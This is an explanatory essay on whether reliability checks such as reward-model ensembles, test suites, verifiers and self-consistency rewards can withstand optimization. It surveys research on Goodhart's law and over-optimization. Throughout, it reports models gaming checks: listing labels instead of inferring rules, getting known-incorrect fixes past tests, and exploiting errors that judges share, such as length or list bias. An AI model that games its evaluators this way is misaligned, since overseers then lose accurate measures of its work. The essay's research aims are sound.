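# Can a reliability check survive an optimizer stronger than the checker?

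## The argument that every reliability check is another target

Developers use scores to train and select AI systems. For example, a language model writes an answer, some procedure rates it, and training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating may come from a person, a set of software tests or a second model. A score used this way is an *evaluation signal*, and it stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer is true. Evaluation signals can be wrong, so developers add *reliability checks*, which are procedures for judging whether to trust a signal on a given output or for a given model. They ask several judges and look for disagreement, compare a model's answers with one another, audit a small sample, or keep some tests hidden. One argument in AI safety is that these checks don't solve the problem, because a check is itself a score, and a strong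 enough optimizer can satisfy it without producing anything good.

The *policy* is the AI system under training or selection, treated as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A *reward model* is a model trained to predict how good people would judge an output to be. OpenAI describes it as a proxy for goals, such as helpfulness, that people can assess only by careful checking. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a search pushes for a high score. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-K selection*, which draws K candidate outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. Reinforcement learning applies more pressure by adjusting the policy itself over many rounds of scoring. Researchers often measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting policy. For best-of-K selection it equals ln K − (K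 − 1)/K, which grows slowly, from about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) with 64 candidates to about 10 with 60,000.

### Goodhart's law

IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the line count an even poorer guide to productivity than before, because programmers can add useless lines. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this example to illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and the line count can illustrate each.

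- **Regressional:** whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its error, so the programmer with the most lines probably also had some long-winded assignments.
- **Extremal:** a relation that holds over the ordinary range can fail outside it, so 100 lines a day may mean more work than 50 while 5,000 means something else is going on.
- **Causal:** an intervention can break the link between measure and goal, as when a manager adopts a layout that spreads each statement over three lines.
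- **Adversarial:** another agent with aims of its own works the measure, like the programmer who pads code for the money.

When a measured score rises while the quality it stands for falls, researchers speak of *reward hacking*.

### The argument, step by step

Goodhart's law concerns measures in general. The argument about reliability checks applies it a second time, to the procedures that are supposed to catch the first failure:

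1. A reliability check takes an output or a policy and returns a verdict.
2. Some bad outputs receive a good verdict. These are the check's *false passes*.
3. Optimization that feels the verdict moves the policy toward the false passes.
4. A stronger optimizer finds more of them.
5. A check on the check also returns a verdict, so everything above applies to it too.

If every step of this argument holds, adding layers of checks never ends the regress, and each layer works only until the optimizer's search is strong enough to defeat it. But some steps are better supported than others.

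The best-documented part of this argument is that checks sometimes pass bad outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to compression. An evaluator reduces many considerations to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score, such as a fabricated proof and a valid one. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a check that runs exactly as intended can accept an undesirable solution, because the tests omit a relevant case or the formal specification leaves out a requirement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, the original tests accept 15.3% of base-model samples that an extended test suite rejects. Only about half of those samples turn out to be wrong on inspection, so the extended suite, which serves here as a check on the check,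 also makes many mistakes.

There is also evidence that training leads models to exploit such gaps. The same synthesis describes a benchmark that asks models to infer a general rule from examples but checks only the labels they predict. Models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

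The claim about stronger optimizers combines two meanings of "stronger": more search and a more capable searcher. More search does find more false passes. *Checking the Checkers* reports attacks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs on which tests grade the proposed fixes. An attacker with a single attempt got a known-incorrect fix past the tests on 18.4% of sampled tasks, and an attacker who kept iterating did so on 28.5%. For more capable searchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner. The true quality of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true one. Two sizes are very few, and Gao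 and colleagues considered their GPT-3-era models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the result may not hold for current systems. It does mean that "stronger" needs a definition before anyone can test the claim.

### Uncertainty as a target

Arbital works through the move from checks to checks on checks using what may be the most natural check, a system's own estimate of how uncertain its score is.

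Suppose someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard error of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard error of $100. Every estimate is right on average, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will pick a losing one about nine times in ten, because the badly measured actions produce the largest overestimates. This is the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of options grows.

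A known remedy is to start with a prior expectation of how good actions tend to be and discount each estimate according to its variance, so that a surprisingly high figure with a $100 error counts for little. This assumes that the prior and the variances are right. If the variance estimate is much too small somewhere in a large space of options, an action there keeps an inflated value, and a wide search will find it. The search then selects for errors in the variance estimates instead of errors in the values.

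In *Goodhart's Curse*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, combines this effect with Goodhart's law. He argues that optimizing a proxy for true values tends to find the places where the proxy overestimates them, even without malice on the optimizer's part. He extends the point to an AI that is unsure what people value and therefore avoids actions that might be very bad by those values. This caution protects people only if the AI is uncertain in the cases where its formal target is wrong. The AI may also learn exactly what a badly defined target implies, and so lose its uncertainty and its reason to hold back. Even "mild optimization", the proposal that a system should search only moderately hard, needs a definition, and the search can select for loopholes in it. Yudkowsky still thinks the proposal is worth pursuing, since a version that works most of the time could prevent a lot of damage.

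Engineers can run a verifier on a batch of robot runs whose outcomes they know, record its errors, and derive a margin that contains the true outcome a stated fraction of the time. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies, notes that this method, conformal prediction, requires later runs to come from the same pool as the calibration batch. Even filtering runs by the verifier's own score changes the pool, so the margin no longer contains the true outcome at the stated rate. Training against the verifier changes the pool again with each round.

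### A worked example

Suppose 1% of a policy's candidate outputs are good, and a check passes 95% of the good candidates and 2% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are good and 95 of these pass. The other 9,900 are bad and 198 of these pass. So 95 of the 293 passing candidates are good. The check is useful because it raises the share of good candidates from 1% to 32%.

If search raises the pass rate among bad candidates to 20%, the check admits 1,980 bad candidates along with the same 95 good ones, and the share of admitted candidates that are good falls to 4.6%. The check itself hasn't changed and would still pass only 2% of the bad candidates in the original sample, so a developer who retests it on that sample will find nothing wrong.

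By Bayes' rule, the odds of good to bad among passing candidates equal the prior odds, 1 to 99, multiplied by the ratio of the good candidates' pass rate to the bad candidates'. That ratio has fallen from 95/2, or 47.5, to 95/20, or 4.75. It depends on the candidates as well as the check, so a published accuracy figure can stop applying even when the check hasn't changed. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical preprint, therefore calls a verifier robust only if its ability to tell good candidates from bad stays above a fixed level against the worst-case generator, one that looks for whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. It argues that proof checkers meet this standard because of their *soundness*: no prover, however capable, can make a sound checker accept a false claim except with a small known probability. Learned reward models often fail to meet it. If that is right, the argument that every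 check is another target has at least one exception, although a proof checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not capture the problem someone wanted solved.

Repeated tries can soon turn a 2% chance of passing bad work into a 20% chance. If an optimizer can produce only bad work on a task, and each try has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of eleven independent tries passes is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. With a hundred tries it is 87%. Real tries are seldom independent. A policy that fails a test in one way tends to fail it the same way again, so blind repetition takes longer to produce a pass, but a policy that learns from each rejection may pass sooner.

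### Reachable errors and large errors

The five steps establish that false passes exist and that search moves toward them. But search also moves toward good outputs, since they pass too. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if search favors the bad outputs over the good ones, which requires that it can reach the checker's errors and that those errors are large enough to outweigh real quality.

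A small experiment shows that an agent can be capable of exploiting a flaw in a check and still not do it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) describes an agent, built around a commercial language model, that designs machine-learning pipelines and explains its choices. The check negates each stated reason and measures how much worse the pipeline does. If the agent calls a feature important, for example, the check removes the feature, retrains, and sees whether accuracy falls. Because the score is an average over claims, the agent could try to raise it by stating one safe claim instead of eight. The agent shortened its lists when the instructions told it to, but never when it was left to search for a high score, even when the check's contribution to the score was much larger than the variation in task performance. Lee and colleagues do not take this as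 evidence that the check is robust. Their runs lasted only 16 to 19 rounds. The feedback also did not include the number of claims, and the version of the score they ran did not always reward a shorter list, so little in the search pointed toward the trick.

The curse can be mild. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for it, and gives a harmless case in which the measure and the goal follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation. The candidate with the highest measure then turns out somewhat worse than expected but is still the best available choice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the error,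 that is, on how quickly very large errors become rare.

The usual way of training on a reward model maximizes the average reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors too much by keeping it close to where it started. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, and prove that whether the penalty works depends on the tail of X. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x; otherwise it is *light-tailed*.

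The penalty is enough if the error has light tails and is independent of quality. True quality then rises as developers relax the penalty, without limit if quality has no upper bound.

When the tail is heavy, some policies defeat the KL penalty. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, but with a small probability c/t it produces an output whose reward exceeds a huge threshold t. This raises the average reward by about c. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most about (c/t) · (−ln p), where p is the probability that the starting policy exceeds t by itself. Under an exponential tail, −ln p grows in proportion to t, so this bound stays the same however high the threshold is. It grows more slowly than t under a heavy tail, so the bound shrinks to zero as t increases. The policy can therefore reach any average reward with almost no measurable drift, while its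 true quality is no better than at the start.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, assigned to tens of thousands of sampled texts. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would incur more than 13 nats of divergence for a gain in reward of less than 0.03, so the penalty would easily outweigh the gain, though a stronger search might have found a worse exploit.

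The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. They describe an error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but is large only for candidates of middling quality. The highest scores then go to middling candidates with large positive errors, and further selection stops improving quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the covariance between goal and error affects how well the measure tracks the goal. It also identifies a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal vanishes among the top candidates while the goal keeps improving. This loss of correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that a check has misled its users.

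In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of the harm from optimizing against a reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to define true quality. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimized policies against them. True quality rose and then fell. Under best-of-K selection it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies, and α and β are fitted constants. It therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers fitted the curve on K up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for K up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar shape, d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later.

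Regressional error alone could not produce that decline, at least with normally distributed noise, because it only makes the gains smaller than the score predicts. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal error, meaning that optimization moved the outputs away from anything the reward model had learned from. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the models they examined, suspect that error and quality were not independent. Either way, the decline happened with ordinary training methods. A KL penalty did not help much in those experiments. It acted like early stopping and did not improve quality for a given amount of drift, though the result may depend on the training settings.

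In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimizing an imperfect proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They varied the environment, true reward and proxy across 30,400 cases in small simulated worlds, such as grids on which an agent walks to a goal, and saw this pattern in 19.3% of them. They explain it geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function is a direction in it. If the proxy and the true reward point less than a right angle apart, the first moves improve both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn, and after that a gain on the proxy may be a loss on the true reward. The loss is less likely the closer the two directions are. One in five is a lot for a routine training procedure, but it doesn't support the claim that optimizing an imperfect signal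 must end badly.

### Training on a check, selecting with it, reading it

Much also depends on how developers use a check's verdict. They can train on it, adding the verdict to the reward so that each round of training moves the policy toward whatever passes. They can select with it, letting the policy produce outputs without contact with the check and keeping those that score best. Or they can only read it, so that neither training nor selection depends on the result.

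Reading a check's verdict exerts no pressure by itself, but a developer who restarts training until the verdict looks right is using it for selection. The pressure from selection grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is mild for a handful. OpenAI reports that in its early experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached a distance of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Selection would need about 60,000 candidates to reach that distance. Hidden tests raise the separate question of how quickly selecting with a test makes it less reliable, compared with training on it.

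The same check can play several of these roles, and developers may misjudge which. Lee and colleagues added their check to the agent's objective with a nominal weight of 0.1. They then computed a *pressure ratio*, the check's average contribution to the objective divided by the standard deviation of the task score across the run. This ratio was between 0.007 and 0.089 on their six tasks, partly because a rule in the code scaled the weight down depending on accuracy. On a credit-scoring task, the rule reduced an intended 0.088 to 0.030. The check had hardly influenced the search, so the absence of gaming in those runs was no evidence that the check could withstand it. The check also broke ties in the final choice of pipeline, an influence that the ratio does not measure.

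The pattern changed when the agent could query the check up to four times per round before committing itself. On four of the six tasks it stated fewer claims and a larger share of them passed, but the faithfulness of its explanations on held-out data declined. The experiment used only one model and three random seeds per condition, and the scoring method may account for part of the decline. Still, it shows that a policy can use a check to select its claims even when the developer intended the check only for inspection.

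People usually vouch for a check by reporting how often it agrees with human judges on a fixed set of examples. Wan and colleagues observe that these rates come from verifiers that nobody has searched against, and so overstate how useful a verifier is for training a policy. A good average may be enough for sorting data or ranking finished policies, because the candidates were produced without access to the score and the errors tend to average out. A training reward, however, must have no region where the score is wrong and a search can reach it, and a verifier with a 99% agreement rate can still have such a region. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last stages of training with both the verifier that supplied the reward and a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against, then reporting the panel's measured gain divided by the original verifier's. A ratio of one means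 that the panel confirms the whole improvement, and zero means that it confirms none, assuming the panel does not share the original verifier's blind spots. They also ask for a direct search for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts, which robotics researchers have yet to do for a learned verifier.

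## Disagreement between reward models as a warning

A developer can check a reward model's reliability by training several models and distrusting outputs on which their scores disagree. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. In the standard statistical model of such data, the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Many different reward functions fit a finite set of comparisons, so two models can do equally well on the data and still score a new kind of output very differently. When they do, the data doesn't determine how good that output is.

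The comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores, so a model could add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data just as well. Raw scores from two models might then differ for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made the models' scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

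### Combining the scores

Researchers call a group of models used together an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores R₁, …, Rₖ of its k members into a single reward. The simplest is the mean, M = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, min(R₁, …, Rₖ). The variance penalty uses M − λV, where V is the average squared distance of the scores from M, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. With four judges and λ = 0.5, each rule can pick a different output:

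| Output | Four judges' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 2 | **8** | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 0 | 5 |
| C | 7, 7, 6, 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | **5.25** |

The best choice depends on which judge is right about A. If the judge that gave A a 2 detected a real flaw, both cautious rules avoid a bad output, but if that judge is wrong, both rules reject the best of the three.

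Coste and colleagues point out that the worst-case rule prevents over-optimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the output. But suppose a fourth output, D, is worthless and all four judges give it a 9. Its scores have zero variance, and it wins under every rule. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several judges make on the same output, and the check cannot detect it.

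Researchers still propose penalizing disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, measures disagreement as the standard deviation across an ensemble of value estimates and tests the method in grid worlds and simulated control tasks.

### The early experiments

In an early test on language models, disagreement between reward models only weakly predicted their errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained model to judge summaries. The members differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in a random reweighting of the data. The researchers treated the labels of a model trained on the full dataset as correct and trained the ensembles on them, so they could measure error exactly. The rank correlation between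 the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test with human labels, choosing which comparisons to learn from by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

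A year later Coste and colleagues got much better results using ensembles against over-optimization. They reused Gao and colleagues' design, with 46,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models instead of just one, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

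Best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates showed no over-optimization under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but the plain mean led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where both cautious rules reduced the decline in true quality but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

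These ensembles also came from a single pretrained model, so the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found does not make the check useless. They measured it on ordinary examples, whereas optimization selects for exceptionally high scores. If one member's mistake produces such a score, the other members will probably disagree. The setup may make ensembles look more reliable than they are, though. Human raters who all like long answers could give every member the same mistaken preference, but random label flips are unlikely to, because they favor no particular feature of a text.

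Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and also tested whether the shared pretrained model was the cause. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

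The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on the Reddit and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different outputs first out of 16 more than half the time. This diversity made ensembles better at selecting Reddit summaries. A larger reward model scored the selected summaries above the starting policy's in 90% of cases when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs, compared with 87.3% when they shared a run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

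Some flaws still got past every ensemble because all its members rewarded them, so their disagreement gave no warning. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's responses were, whether it trained on the ensemble or on any one of three members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Policies rewarded for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for factual errors.

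The evaluation had a similar weakness, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles it was used to evaluate. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, as an evaluator, they found more reward hacking.

### Why the members err together

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures by noting that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far away. Optimization can move the policy's outputs far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, people preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries in the training data. Each model can learn from this to score longer summaries slightly higher, and the data contains no extremely long summaries to correct it.

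A simple model shows how much the penalty depends on diversity among the members. Suppose each member's score rises linearly with length beyond the training data, and the slopes have mean m and standard deviation s across members. At a distance d beyond the data, the mean score has risen by md and the variance is s²d². The penalized score is therefore md − λs²d², which peaks at d = m/(2λs²). With m = 1 and λ = 0.5, the peak is at about d = 11 if s = 0.3, but at d = 100 if s = 0.1. If the members have similar slopes, the policy may therefore keep drifting long after true quality has started to fall. Under the worst-case rule, the drift never stops in this model if every slope is positive.

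Judges from different companies can also err together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs. The three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller open models in two ways, provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The experiment did not identify what caused the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise concludes that correlated errors make disagreement across models unreliable.

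### What the scores cannot identify

A more diverse ensemble has fewer shared errors, but its scores still cannot show how many remain. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a short argument. They write judge j's score for an output as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the output's true quality, bⱼ is a constant that the judge adds to every response to that prompt, and eⱼ is its error on this particular output. The errors average zero over the candidate outputs, because bⱼ absorbs any constant part. The proof then goes as follows:

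1. Take any function h that assigns a number to each output and averages zero over the candidates.
2. Add h to the true quality, which becomes q + h.
3. Subtract h from every judge's error, which becomes eⱼ − h.
4. Add up the parts. The score is (q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h), which is rⱼ again.

The scores have not changed, so their mean, minimum, variance, correlations and anything else a developer could compute from them are also the same. But true quality has changed, so the error that all the judges share has changed too.

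Suppose two outputs, P and Q, are equally likely, and every judge gives P a 7 and Q a 5. The judges may be right. Or P may be worth 5 and Q worth 7, with every judge overrating P by 2 and underrating Q by 2. The judges agree in both cases, but in the second case the ensemble picks the worse output.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate what disagreement does measure. If each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part uⱼ, and there are J judges, then

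- the variance of the ensemble's mean error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance V of the scores, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, if the judges add the same constant.

The shared part of the judges' error does not affect their disagreement. If four judges have no shared error and an independent part with variance 4, their expected disagreement is 3 and the variance of their mean error is 1. If the shared part instead has variance 4 and the independent part 0.4, expected disagreement falls tenfold to 0.3, while the variance of their mean error roughly quadruples to 4.1. The second ensemble looks more consistent even though it is less accurate.

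The proof is algebraic and does not depend on the kind of judge. It allows the shared error to take any form, so a method that assumes a particular form can get around it. *JABER* (2026), which concerns quality control for data labeled by people and AI models, describes one such method, CARE, which models the judges' scores as a mixture of underlying quality and factors that influence several judges at once. The result is only as good as this assumed structure, which the scores alone cannot confirm. Afrin and Shihab tried CARE with five judges on 120 math problems, choosing among 32 answers to each. It did not select measurably better answers than the plain mean, and neither did the worst-case rule or a penalty for disagreement. However, the model that produced the answers was right only 3% of the time, so no rule had much chance to do better than the others.

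### One anchor and two

The alternative is an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an expert's rating or an exact check of the answer. A developer can subtract the anchor's value from each judge's score, adjust for the judge's constant, and treat the remainder as the judge's error.

This works if the anchor is perfect. If the anchor is off by η, the subtraction gives eⱼ − η for every judge, so the anchor's mistake looks like an error that the judges share. If η has variance τ² and is independent of the judges' errors, it adds τ² to every estimated variance and covariance of those errors but leaves the judges' disagreement unchanged. The developer may therefore blame the judges for the anchor's mistakes.

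Errors in the benchmark's reference labels may partly explain the correlation of 0.56 among the three frontier judges, since all three were scored against the same labels. Suppose 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 5% of the pairs. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.33, even though their actual errors were uncorrelated. When Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of them, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for the ten judges made from smaller models, which were right only about 63% of the time, so bad labels accounted for a small part of their apparent errors. The effect could be much larger for very accurate judges.

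Two anchors can solve the problem if their errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The developer measures judge j's error against one anchor and judge k's against the other, then averages the product (eⱼ − η₁)(eₖ − η₂) over many outputs. The terms containing an anchor's error average to roughly zero, which leaves the true covariance of the two judges' errors. Repeating this for all pairs of judges shows how large their shared errors typically are, but not which outputs have them.

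The independence condition is strict. If both anchors have the same blind spot as the judges, the subtraction removes the shared error everywhere and the calculation detects none. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a judge kept out of the ensemble. When they compared two learned anchors from different model families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on grade-school math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where exact verification is usually unavailable.

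Sample size is another obstacle. The two-anchor method recovered the right answer in simulations. Afrin and Shihab also tried to guarantee a limit on how far search could inflate the ensemble's score on real math problems, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. The covariances, like the margins from conformal prediction, hold only for the pool of candidates on which developers measured them.

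### Conservative training

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) claims that keeping a policy close to familiar outputs before optimizing it against reward models can make later reward hacking worse. Doing so would seem an obvious precaution if reward models become unreliable far from their training data.

Sahoo and colleagues trained a policy of 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. They then optimized versions trained with β at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 against the mean score of three reward models. They measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and damage by summing, over the run, how far the growth in the reward models' score exceeded the growth in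 accuracy. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, respectively, so the most conservative policy did worst. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training narrows the range of the policy's responses, and that optimization then exploits the reward models' disagreement within that range.

The experiment gives this claim very little support. It reports one damage figure for each value of β, without error bars. Three unrelated results would fall into the predicted order one time in six, so the reported significance level of p < 0.05 cannot come from their ranking. The narrowing is also hardly visible, since the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of their variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions. The proof in the appendix has entropy rising with β, which is the opposite of the proposition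 it is supposed to establish.

The measure of damage is also flawed. The gap between the reward models' score and accuracy was negative for most of the run, which by the paper's definition means accuracy had grown faster than the score, relative to their starting values. In the least conservative version, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A number that large suggests the starting accuracy was measured as zero, because the formula divides by the starting value plus a tiny constant. The damage total ignores negative gaps, so this version would have registered no damage at any step where the policy solved even a few problems, and it could look safest for a reason unrelated to hacking.

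β also set the strength of the penalty for drift during the later optimization, so the three runs differed in more than their earlier training. Conservative training may still have the effect that Sahoo and colleagues describe, but showing it would take repeated runs, a sound measure of damage and the same later penalty for every policy.

### What disagreement does detect

If judges on a common scale give the same output different scores, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement can therefore expose individual judges' errors, which a policy exploits when it trains on a single reward model. Afrin and Shihab add that it can point to ambiguous prompts, to ranges where the scores are badly calibrated, and to examples where more human labels would change the ensemble's verdict. They warn against using it as a simple filter, since discarding every example with high disagreement may remove difficult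 but useful cases and keep the ones on which all the judges are confidently wrong.

Disagreement between reward models can also show that a policy has overfitted to one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more about how to rank a policy's outputs as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. In the noisy-label experiments of Coste and colleagues, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, which would have been a clear warning to anyone monitoring it.

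With the variance penalty in the reward, the variance grew by only about 20%. Low variance is harder to interpret when training directly penalizes it, because the policy may have avoided the reward models' errors or moved to errors they all share. Coste and colleagues could tell that quality had improved because they had the larger reward model's score. Developers without a comparable model can use the untouched panel that Wan and colleagues propose, preferably with members from separate pretraining runs.

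## Agreement among a model's own answers as a reward

Developers can also look for agreement without training any judges, by asking one model the same question many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each attempt can take a different route, and the most common final answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. Researchers call this check *self-consistency*. It depends on the model making different mistakes on different attempts. If seven of sixteen attempts at a calculation give 12 and the other nine give nine different numbers, 12 is probably right. But if the model keeps making the same mistake, the check fails, just as an ensemble fails when its judges share a mistake.

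Taking a vote among a finished model's answers puts no pressure on the model. *Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, does, because it rewards the model for agreeing with itself. It needs no answer key, so developers can train a model on the very questions it has to answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit the less it rests on independent evidence, and in TTRL all the evidence comes from the model under training. (Scoring answers against those of a second model, known as peer prediction, is a different method.)

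### One update

TTRL commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares the responses to a question with one another. One update goes as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times, say 16.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each response's *advantage*.
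5. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong value 45% of the time, the right value 35% of the time, and various other values the rest of the time. A group of 16 responses might contain seven with the wrong value, six with the right one and three with others. The mean reward is 7/16, or 0.44, and the standard deviation is 0.50. The seven wrong responses therefore get an advantage of +1.13, and the other nine get −0.88, so training makes the six right responses less likely, along with the three others.

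If all 16 responses agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to training, so once a wrong answer is unanimous, only training on other questions can change it.

### How the most common answer takes over

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer to a single question. In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is just the answer's own probability. Under one standard form of policy gradient, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of any two answers then satisfy

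d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁ − p₂.

The more common answer becomes more likely relative to the less common one, and this happens faster as the gap between them widens. Unless something counteracts this, the model eventually gives the answer that was most common at the start with probability 1.

For the question above, let each round of training multiply every answer's probability p by eᵖ and then rescale so that the total is 1, with the stray 20% split evenly among ten answers:

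| Round | Wrong value | Right value | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| 4 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 6 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| 10 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

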